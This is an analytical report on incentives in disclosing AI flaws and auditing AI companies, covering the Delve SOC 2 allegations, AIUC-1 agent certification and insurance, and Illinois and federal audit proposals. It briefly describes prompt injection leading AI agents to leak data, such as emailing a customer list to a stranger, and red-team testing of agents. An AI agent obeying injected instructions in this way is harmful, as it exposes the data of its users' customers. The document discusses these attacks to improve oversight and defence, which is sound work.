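Assume that p is 10%, that the warning raises the chance of an attack to 40%, and that any attack hits every customer still exposed. Without the warning, the expected number of customers harmed is 50. The warning lowers that number to 40 if 80% of customers act on it, but raises it to 100 if only half do.

A warning is most useful when it reaches people quickly and tells attackers little. A CVE helps a warning reach people quickly, although security teams already have many CVEs to read. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a forecast of about 70,000 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025.

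For Comment and Control, a short advisory would have done more good than harm, at least once all three vendors had dealt with their reports. Attackers already knew about prompt injection in general, so a brief warning would have taught them little, and users could have restricted the agents at once. Instead, the first widely noticed warning was Guan's post, which included far more technical detail than users needed. Vendors that stay silent to keep information from attackers also lose control over how much of it is eventually published.

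Left to itself, Marlow would tend to stay silent when its customers would want a warning, because the warning would embarrass Marlow, while customers would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes for its open-source reports, a technique that could make delay easier to check. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but anyone who later receives the document can confirm that it matches. Marlow could post the hash of every flaw report on the day it arrives and publish the report itself after a repair. Customers would then see how many reports were outstanding and could later work out how long Marlow had taken. They couldn't tell if Marlow left a report out, but the researcher who sent it could check for its hash and complain.

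### Proposals for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for improving how flaws in general-purpose AI systems are reported. The proposals cover flaws of every kind, including harmful outputs that a traditional security team might not treat as its concern.

The first proposal is a standard flaw report, together with rules of conduct for researchers. The report would record details such as the system's version, how to reproduce the problem and whom it could affect. A standard report would be especially useful for agents. If every report gave the number of attempts and successes, an engineer at Marlow would know that an attack worked 3 times in 60, and wouldn't reject the report after failing to reproduce the attack five times.

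They also want AI companies to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and to offer researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. A company would give up little by offering one, but the promise binds only that company, so Marlow's wouldn't protect a researcher whose test reached the calendar company's servers.

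The third proposal is a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone it might affect. Guan expects other agents, such as those that read email or workplace chat, to have the same weakness as the three he tested. A centre could have warned their makers privately, without waiting for Anthropic, Google or GitHub to publish anything.

Such a centre would make a leak more likely with each recipient it added, and it would attract the same flood of machine-written reports that ended curl's bounty. It would also need a rule for what happens when a vendor does nothing. If the centre could publish a short warning after a fixed period, Marlow would have a reason to repair the flaw or write its own notice before then. Without that power, the centre would share information among vendors, but customers would still depend on each vendor's willingness to tell them.

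## Two cases of certification: Delve and AIUC-1

Marlow's customers can't read its audit report, but many will want outside assurance before signing a contract. Marlow can offer them a standard security report or a certificate. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published under a pseudonym in March 2026, accuses a startup that helps companies obtain such reports of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. The author is a former client of the startup. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, applies directly to AI agents, and the company behind it also tests the agents and sells insurance on them.

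### Who a SOC 2 report is for

American companies that buy software commonly ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how the seller protects customer data. The accountant examines controls, or safeguards, such as limiting who can open a database or deleting a customer's records after the customer leaves. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) traces these reports to 2011. The reports follow standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

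Marlow would pay for the report to win sales, and a corporate customer would read it. The people with the most to lose are those whose names and addresses are in the customer's database, and they will probably never hear of the report. Some of Delve's clients handle health records, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), so the people at risk in those cases are patients.

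A reader who doesn't bear the harm may not read an audit report closely. DeepDelver says that quite a few large companies never looked at the report and only ticked an internal box. Others asked for the penetration test behind it. DeepDelver's company had run only an automated scan, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. It had also sent customers questionnaire answers it knew were false. If this account is accurate, the company benefited from the weak audit until a customer asked for the evidence. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may end up liable.

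A SOC 2 report also provides little evidence about whether an agent is safe. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. Marlow could have excellent controls over its employees' laptops and still sell an agent that emails the customer list to a stranger.

### When a platform brings the auditor its clients

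Dozens of software companies now help clients prepare for SOC 2. Their tools can collect evidence automatically, which saves the client and the auditor time. Most of these companies aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some have built networks of accountants and refer their clients to them.

This changes whose business the auditor is afraid to lose. Suppose an accountant charges $2,000 for a report. If a client came directly to the accountant, refusing to approve the client's controls would put one $2,000 fee at risk each year. But if a platform sends the accountant 300 clients a year, its referrals are worth $600,000 a year. If one refusal raises the chance of losing the platform's business by 10 percentage points, it costs the accountant $60,000 on average. With $1 million to lose from a scandal, as in the earlier example, the accountant would gain by refusing only if the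 chance of exposure exceeded 6%. For the client that came directly, the threshold would be at most 0.2%.

The AICPA's ethics rules treat such arrangements as a threat to independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists warning signs, including heavy dependence on one platform's referrals, deadlines that the platform sets, and packages in which the platform fixes the auditor's fee. An accountant who can't reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level should decline the work. But the accountant is the first to judge whether the threat is acceptable, and the $600,000 may influence that judgement.

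Prices can reveal a problem before any report does. DeepDelver says that Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 with certification to ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and 200 hours of penetration testing included. At £500 a day, the bottom of NCC Group's listed range, those 200 hours (25 working days) would cost £12,500 on their own. Many auditors in Gujarat also couldn't have afforded proper measurements on their fees. An introductory discount might explain a low price for one client, but a platform couldn't sell many packages on those terms and deliver all the work.

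### What Delve's accuser alleges

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million. It promised to use AI to get clients through SOC 2 in days.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been publicly accessible. DeepDelver's article followed on March 18, 2026, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*. Delve first responded publicly in its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

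| Matter | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them before an auditor saw any evidence | Delve provides drafts, and licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Similar wording | Delve copied hundreds of reports from one template and changed little more than the client's details | Shared standards lead to shared wording, and auditors supply the templates |
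| Evidence | Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place | These were templates for clients to edit |
| Choice of auditor | Over six months, more than 99% of clients went to two firms, Accorp and Gradient, and auditors approved reports without real checks | Clients may bring their own auditor or pick an accredited firm from Delve's network |

The two sides agree on more than the table suggests. Delve accepts that the spreadsheet was its own, that it gave clients ready-made documents and that it prepared draft reports. In its description of the process, the draft also comes before the auditor's tests. That order would be harmless if the draft only described the client's systems, but a serious breach if it already stated the test results, as DeepDelver alleges. Delve's answer doesn't address that allegation.

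Delve's position changed somewhat in early April. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping any automation used in audits, and offering every active client a free new audit. Kaushik also wrote that an attacker had become a client under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether the documents show what DeepDelver claims. The free audits are hard to reconcile with Kaushik's assurance in December, which DeepDelver reproduces, that the leak had no effect on the validity of clients' reports, though they aren't an admission of fraud.

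Development Corporate, a business blog, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". An investor may cut ties to protect its reputation, so the removal isn't independent evidence of fraud.

### What the leaked reports can show

DeepDelver searched the text of 494 SOC 2 files from the leak for one sentence about security software on employees' devices and found it in 493 of them. People often cite this result as proof that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, but it shows only that they shared that sentence, which could easily happen if the companies used the same list of controls.

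The auditors' test results are stronger evidence. The leak contained 259 Type II reports, and all of them stated that the client had suffered no security incident, made no significant change to key staff and lost no customer during the period under review. They also omitted the same word from the conclusion about security incidents. A common standard can explain why every client had a rule for deleting a former customer's data, but not why none of the 259 lost a customer during the period. If each client had a 5% chance of losing one, the chance that none did would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million.

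Somebody therefore very likely filled in these results without checking each client. It is unclear whether an accountant checked them later. Kaushik called the leaked files drafts, and a draft might contain default text that the auditor is supposed to replace, but DeepDelver says the auditors signed the same template. Comparing each draft with the signed report and the auditor's working papers would largely settle the matter. If an auditor had changed the result wherever a client had lost a customer, the default text would be careless but not fraudulent.

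We also can't tell from Delve's case how common such audits are, because it became public through a leak and nobody has examined a random sample of reports from other platforms. But there were signs of a wider problem before the scandal. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some sellers would be identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman loses business to cheap competitors, so O'Brien had a reason to criticise them, but anyone who can get five reports can easily check his claim.

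### Does the LiteLLM attack say anything about its certificate?

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program that connects applications to AI models, had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. In late March 2026, attackers got the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released two versions that stole passwords and access keys. The compliance website ComplianceHub reports that these versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies AI developers with expert workers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

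The attack is weak evidence about the quality of LiteLLM's audit. A thorough SOC 2 auditor might have checked how the company protected its publishing credentials, but only if the agreed scope included the release of its open-source code. An audit of its paid hosting service might not have covered that. Companies with careful auditors also suffer attacks. If half of all certificates were worthless and a company with a worthless one were twice as likely to suffer an attack, an attack would raise the chance that the company's certificate was worthless only from 50% to 67%. "Twice as likely" is a generous assumption, because a SOC 2 report mostly covers internal controls.

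A second incident adds little evidence about the quality of Delve's audits. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had also handled the certifications of Context AI, a startup that trains AI agents. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. If 1% of companies like these had a serious incident each year, Delve's customers would have about 17 a year on average, whatever the quality of their audits.

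LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, soon announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports through Vanta, one of Delve's competitors, and was looking for independent auditors. The announcement doesn't mention Delve. LiteLLM may have concluded that its old certificates were unreliable, or that customers would no longer accept them. Vanta is also a compliance platform, so the choice of auditor matters more than the change of platform. An auditor that LiteLLM finds itself has less reason to worry about losing a platform's referrals.

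At least one of the lawsuits against Mercor, *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants. The complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 files, and CorrMag reports that the complaint refers to a whistleblower's revelations about Delve, so the figure is probably not independent confirmation of DeepDelver's account. Mercor was never Delve's customer, so the plaintiffs would have to connect Delve's work for LiteLLM to the theft of Mercor's data. ComplianceHub notes that their claims are unproven. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they might obtain the working papers that outsiders lack.

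### How the accounting profession responded

The AICPA's response addressed the same pattern without naming Delve. Accountants who audit companies undergo peer review, in which another accountant examines a sample of a firm's work. In May 2026, the AICPA told these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timetable looks unreasonable or other warning signs appear, they may pull several reports, often about five, and compare them. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards.

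Comparing several of a firm's reports is a kind of back-check that takes little work. A reviewer who reads only one report can't detect copying. If 40% of a firm's reports came from one template, five chosen at random would include at least two copies about two-thirds of the time. But the comparison shows only whether the wording differs. An accountant who did no testing could ask an AI model to word each report differently, and a reviewer would then have to ask for the underlying evidence. In Gujarat, inspectors went back to the chimney and measured again. The equivalent for SOC 2 would be to contact the client and repeat a few of the tests, such as checking whether former employees can still log in.

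A finding against a firm can lead to an outside review of its completed work or changes to how it manages quality. From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers before they examined firms that do SOC 2 work. These measures make an auditor who signs too quickly more likely to be caught, but a platform can still send hundreds of clients to the accountant it chooses.

### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

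According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its certification standard, AIUC-1, covers what SOC 2 leaves out. It has more than 50 requirements, grouped under safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, and the accounting firm Sensiba has since received provisional approval to do so.

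AIUC does many of the jobs that different organisations do for SOC 2. The table draws mainly on Zeltser.

| Job | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AICPA | AIUC, with advice from security executives |
| Approves auditors | State authorities license accountants | AIUC |
| Decides what to submit | The company under review | The agent's vendor |
| Chooses the auditor | The company, sometimes through a platform | The vendor |
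| Collects evidence and writes the report | The auditor | The auditor |
| Tests the product | The auditor tests the company's controls | AIUC attacks the agent |
| Gives the final verdict | The auditor signs an opinion | AIUC issues a certificate |
| Sells related insurance | Nobody as part of the process | AIUC |

Marlow can choose a lenient auditor for the paperwork but not a lenient technical tester, because AIUC does all the testing. That removes one of the main pressures in the SOC 2 market. But if AIUC overlooked a kind of attack, no agent would be tested for it during certification. Vendors that find AIUC too strict may also turn to a rival certificate if one becomes popular.

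Scope is a more immediate weakness. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so each vendor can choose what to submit and which tools and data to include in the test. Marlow could submit its sales agent with the calendar tool disconnected and truthfully advertise the result. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that vendors can meet some of the safety and society requirements, which depend more on judgement, with documents alone.

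AIUC tests agents extensively. When the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained the certificate, its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, as AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many different attacks AIUC used and how often it repeated each one. Running 5,000 different attacks once each would cover many kinds of attack but miss most of those that work only occasionally. Running 200 attacks 25 times each would catch more of these but cover far fewer kinds. It also matters whether AIUC writes new attacks for each agent, since new attacks did far better than stock ones in CAISI's test.

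AIUC retests the agent every quarter between annual audits. This suits agents better than a yearly check because the underlying model may change at any time. If a harmful change happens at a random point in the year, the next quarterly test is about six and a half weeks away on average, compared with six months for an annual one. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who just looks for the badge on Marlow's website won't see the quarterly results. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to ask for the latest ones.

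### Would AIUC lose money on a bad certificate?

In Zeltser's summary, Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step of this arrangement. AIUC gains if more vendors buy certificates, and it controls how hard a certificate is to get. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings paid for by bond issuers.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. One of them, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test Toyota's cars. Fortune also recounts how car insurers built crash-test standards. Those insurers paid for crashes themselves, so a weak standard would have cost them money. AIUC's reply is convincing only if AIUC also pays a large part of the claims.

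AIUC probably doesn't pay claims on its policies itself. In February 2026, it issued ElevenLabs a policy that covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an AI's false statements. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says that traditional insurers back the policy, and Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to an interview with an AIUC founder, mentions Lloyd's of London. Companies that arrange insurance on behalf of insurers usually earn a commission on each premium. Some also earn a contingent commission, an extra payment that shrinks as claims rise.

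Suppose AIUC earns 20% of premiums, plus a contingent commission of 20% of what remains after the first commission and any claims. A lenient standard attracts 100 vendors, each paying $30,000 for insurance, and leads to $1 million in claims. A strict standard turns away 30 of those vendors and prevents the claims. These numbers are all assumptions, and the example ignores other costs.

| | Lenient standard | Strict standard |
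|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $3,000,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Claims | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AIUC's basic commission | $600,000 | $420,000 |
| AIUC's contingent commission | $280,000 | $336,000 |
| AIUC's total | $880,000 | $756,000 |
| Left for the insurers | $1,120,000 | $1,344,000 |

AIUC earns more from the lenient standard, although the insurers would prefer the strict one. The insurers prefer the strict standard once claims under the lenient one exceed $720,000, but AIUC prefers it only once those claims exceed $1.62 million. Fees for certification and testing would widen the gap. If AIUC kept all the premiums and paid all the claims itself, it would earn $2 million from the lenient standard and $2.1 million from the strict one, so the founders' argument would hold.

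The insurers can still discipline AIUC by inspecting its test results, demanding harder tests or refusing to back its policies, which would leave it with no insurance to sell. Sherlock's cover for Euler worked similarly, with outside investors supplying much of the money at risk. An insurer is a better check than most readers of a certificate because it loses money when the certificate is wrong.

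But insurers will need time to learn whether the certificates are any good. Suppose 100 insured agents would produce an average of one claim a year under a strict standard and two under a lenient one. There would still be two or more claims in about 26% of years under the strict standard, and one or none in about 41% of years under the lenient one. Insurers would therefore learn very little about AIUC's standard from a single year's claims. They also can't learn from a leak that nobody traces to the agent, because it produces no claim.

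The insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to be strict about vendors that buy the certificate without a policy, or about harm that a policy excludes. Marlow's customers could ask whether AIUC has insured the agent, for how much, and whether the policy covers their own losses as well as Marlow's. If the policy had a high limit at a reasonable premium, they would know that somebody with money at stake had looked at the agent and accepted the risk.

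Buyers also have some influence over the standard. Sensiba says that more than 250 security executives support it, many of them at companies that will have to decide whether to trust an AIUC-1 certificate. These executives have a reason to object if the certificate becomes too easy to get. Their influence depends on whether AIUC has to follow their advice and whether their own companies examine the details behind a certificate.

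### When an AI company buys the tester

A tester's incentives can also change when another company buys it. OpenAI's deal to buy Promptfoo puts a maker of software for testing AI applications under the control of a company whose own products need testing. When Promptfoo's staff test OpenAI's products, the purchase lowers their grade for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale from 2 to 1, regardless of their skill.

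A testing firm owned by an AI developer would have a subtler conflict of interest if Marlow's agent failed a test and the fault could lie in either the model or Marlow's instructions. The firm would have a reason to blame the instructions if Marlow rented the model from the firm's owner, and to blame the model if Marlow rented it from a competitor. In the second case, the owner might also learn about its rival's weaknesses before the rival does. A security vendor that bought a testing firm would gain most from finding the flaws that its own products claim to block.

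Customers would find it hard to check a general promise of independence. More specific terms would help, such as withholding clients' results from the parent company and running the same attacks on every developer's models. Publishing the test software would let outsiders repeat those attacks and notice if the owner removed one that its own models failed. They would find it harder to notice an attack the owner had chosen never to add.

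## Laws and proposals on choosing, paying and checking auditors

Marlow's customers have little power to make it hire a strict auditor or publish the auditor's findings. Legislators can require both, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Some proposals in Congress would go further. The laws and proposals in this section show what lawmakers and experts want from auditors, but it is too early to tell whether the rules work, because the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028.

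### What counts as independent in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each "large frontier developer" to hire a third party every year, from January 1, 2028, to audit its compliance with the Act's safety rules. Large frontier developers are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

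The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor counts as independent only if neither side has a financial interest in the other and the developer does not make the fee depend on the audit's results. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The rule on fees stops a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report. Marlow's fixed-fee audit would already comply, but its auditor still has a reason to please Marlow, because it wants next year's contract. The Act lets a developer replace its auditor after a critical report. It also sets no limit on how long the same auditor can stay, whereas even the old system in Gujarat limited auditors to three years in a row. The Act doesn't include the random assignment, central payment or back-checks that Duflo and colleagues tested there.

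The Act doesn't define "financial interest". A firm that owned shares in the developer would presumably break the rule, but it is less clear whether a firm that sold the developer $10 million of consulting a year would. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which suggests that the law allows some conflicts if the auditor discloses them.

The rules on access and publication are stronger. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read sensitive papers on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, from which Marlow's customers would learn far more than from a certificate. The developer may remove trade secrets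 and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally say what kind of information it removed and why.

State officials receive a redacted copy too, so they would struggle to tell whether a developer had removed too much. METR's investigators could at least state publicly that OpenAI's cuts had left their main conclusions intact. The Act doesn't give auditors a similar right, and it allows developers to require them to keep information confidential.

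The developer also influences what the auditor checks. It writes and publishes its own framework, which must cover ten topics, such as how it secures unreleased models and how it responds to serious incidents. The auditor assesses whether the developer followed this framework and the Act's other rules, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to comply. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which might reveal that the framework is weak, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to search for flaws the way Marlow's testers did.

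The Act penalises only developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and $3 million for each later one. An auditor who signs a false report might still face a lawsuit under other laws. The Act also bans misleading statements about safety, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A clean report from a lenient auditor could therefore protect the developer, because it would make that defence easier.

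### Disclosure in California, New York and the EU

The Illinois law borrows much of its structure from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Those laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as the notable difference. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California, where the law is already in force, and within 72 hours in New York from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

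Incident reports can still make auditors more honest by making it easier to trace a failure to the auditor, which raises h in the earlier condition for honest reporting. Illinois also requires incident reports within 72 hours, but it exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, and its annual public summary, due from 2029, will contain only anonymised totals. Officials could therefore connect a failure to an audit, but most of the auditor's potential clients could not.

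Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because they generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. But Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to request access to the model, including its source code. These experts do not depend on the developer for a fee. The Commission can use this power only to check compliance when it lacks enough information or to investigate serious risks, so the evaluation is closer to an inspection than to a yearly audit.

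The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers also calls for independent external evaluators for the riskiest models. A developer doesn't need them if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

### A private market with stricter rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors judge a developer's practices against regulations and the industry's best practice, as well as the developer's own promises. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose their own measures and could adjust the scope when they found something unexpected, so a developer could not easily keep them away from a weak component.

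The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. They depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust, whereas Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades describe the auditor's independence. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. METR's investigators could not have ruled it out at OpenAI, because OpenAI controlled the logs they read.

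The conclusions would also expire when their main assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. An annual report under the Illinois law could stay on a developer's website for months after such a change.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and want companies to use standard contract terms that prevent shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Without a cooling-off period, an auditor might soften a finding about a company in the hope of getting a better-paid job there.

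Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares, which a cooling-off period doesn't address. An auditor with $500,000 of a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if a critical report lowered the price by 4%, however long ago the auditor left the company. Selling the shares would remove this incentive, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. If the auditor were assigned to a competitor instead, the incentive would be to write a critical report, since that might raise the value of the shares.

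Limiting the share of income an auditor may earn from one client would reduce the harm to the auditor of losing that client. Arruñada's argument that independence depends on how widely a firm's income is spread supports such a limit. But the limit would be hard to apply in a market with so few clients. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15% of its income. A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit because it has thousands of other clients, though it may know less about AI.

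Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, their most useful proposal for honest reporting may be an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could punish auditors by revoking their accreditation.

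Suppose a firm audits six developers, each worth $5 million to it in future business. A damaging report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, so reporting costs the firm $1.5 million on average. If the firm were caught hiding a problem, it would lose its accreditation and all $30 million of business, so it does better by reporting once the chance of being caught exceeds 5%. An oversight body that re-examined one audit in five and found half of the hidden problems in them would bring that chance to 10%. That would be enough for this firm, but not for a new firm with only two such clients, whose threshold is 15%.

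Some of the paper's contributors have a stake in its recommendations, including staff of METR, AIUC and Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models. More mandatory auditing would bring such organisations more work. But they know the practical obstacles well, and some of the proposed rules would restrict them too.

### Federal proposals

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to have an independent external auditor assess whether its internal controls were working, and to have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports.

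The companies have since promised to hire those auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so they may hire auditors before there is a standard to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

Proposals in Congress differ most over whether the auditor should work for the government. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three major bills. Under the act, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block dangerous ones. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions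 their models take against third parties.

Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model's release, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, much as in Illinois. Under one stricter rule, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could not keep the finding to itself. But the evaluator would still decide whether a risk was imminent,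 and might decide it was not in order to keep its client.

The table compares the Illinois law with the SAFE AI Act, Anthropic's draft and the proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It leaves out California and New York because they don't require audits.

| | Illinois SB 315 | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer | The government, which supplies the evaluators | Not stated | The developer, under standard terms that prevent shopping |
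| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | Not stated | The developer may pay, whatever the result | The developer for now, with research on alternatives |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Models before internal or external use, from inside the company | Not stated | Non-public information, in proportion to the assurance level |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Nobody routinely | Not stated | Not stated, though evaluators must register | An "auditor of auditors" |
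| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | Not stated | Not stated, though imminent risks go to the government | A summary or redacted report |
| Who is liable | The developer, up to $1 million for a first violation | The developer, including for a model's unintended actions | Not stated | Auditors can lose accreditation, but good-faith work gets legal protection |

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says the act would bring in "an outside set of eyes". Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the Illinois audit requirement.

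After safety advocates criticised its draft AI safety bill, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that would override state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

Under an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, a federal centre would license and supervise the private auditors whom developers had to hire, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes audits twice a year and a legal shield for the licensed auditors. The shield might attract more firms to the work, but it would also reduce what an auditor could lose by hiding a problem, so the threat of losing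 a licence would have to be serious enough to deter this.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Critics doubt that enough people know how to do these audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, objects that third-party audits would rely on methods and deliverables that don't yet exist, and that somebody would have to build a body of private assessors from scratch. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but no such standards exist for frontier AI safety.

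Brundage and colleagues would let specialist firms work together on one audit, so that no firm needed every skill. Illinois also allows auditors to contract with outside experts and gives them until 2028 to prepare. This could plausibly work because the number of audits is small. If ten developers each needed ten auditors for three months a year, the work would take 25 person-years annually. But some rules that protect independence worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. A two-year cooling-off period would bar people who had just left an AI company from auditing, even though their recent experience is what makes them useful.

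Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, and most covered developers earn much more. The same audit would burden a young company more heavily. Revenue thresholds avoid this, but they also exempt some developers that could afford an audit. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that a well-funded developer with no revenue would escape the full audit duty in the June draft, even if its models were as dangerous as its competitors'.

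Developers also worry that an auditor who can examine a model and its safeguards might leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Illinois permits similar precautions. These seem reasonable for controlling auditors' access, but they don't justify letting the developer alone decide what the public may read, since a statement like METR's about the cuts reveals no secrets.

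The Delve allegations illustrate another danger, that auditors will just fill in a template. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work. Giving auditors more freedom to choose their tests would make audits less formulaic, but would also make a superficial audit harder to recognise. In Gujarat, a fixed list of pollutants at least prevented plants from leaving out their worst one. A sensible compromise would be a short list of compulsory tests, with time and money reserved for an open-ended search for other problems.

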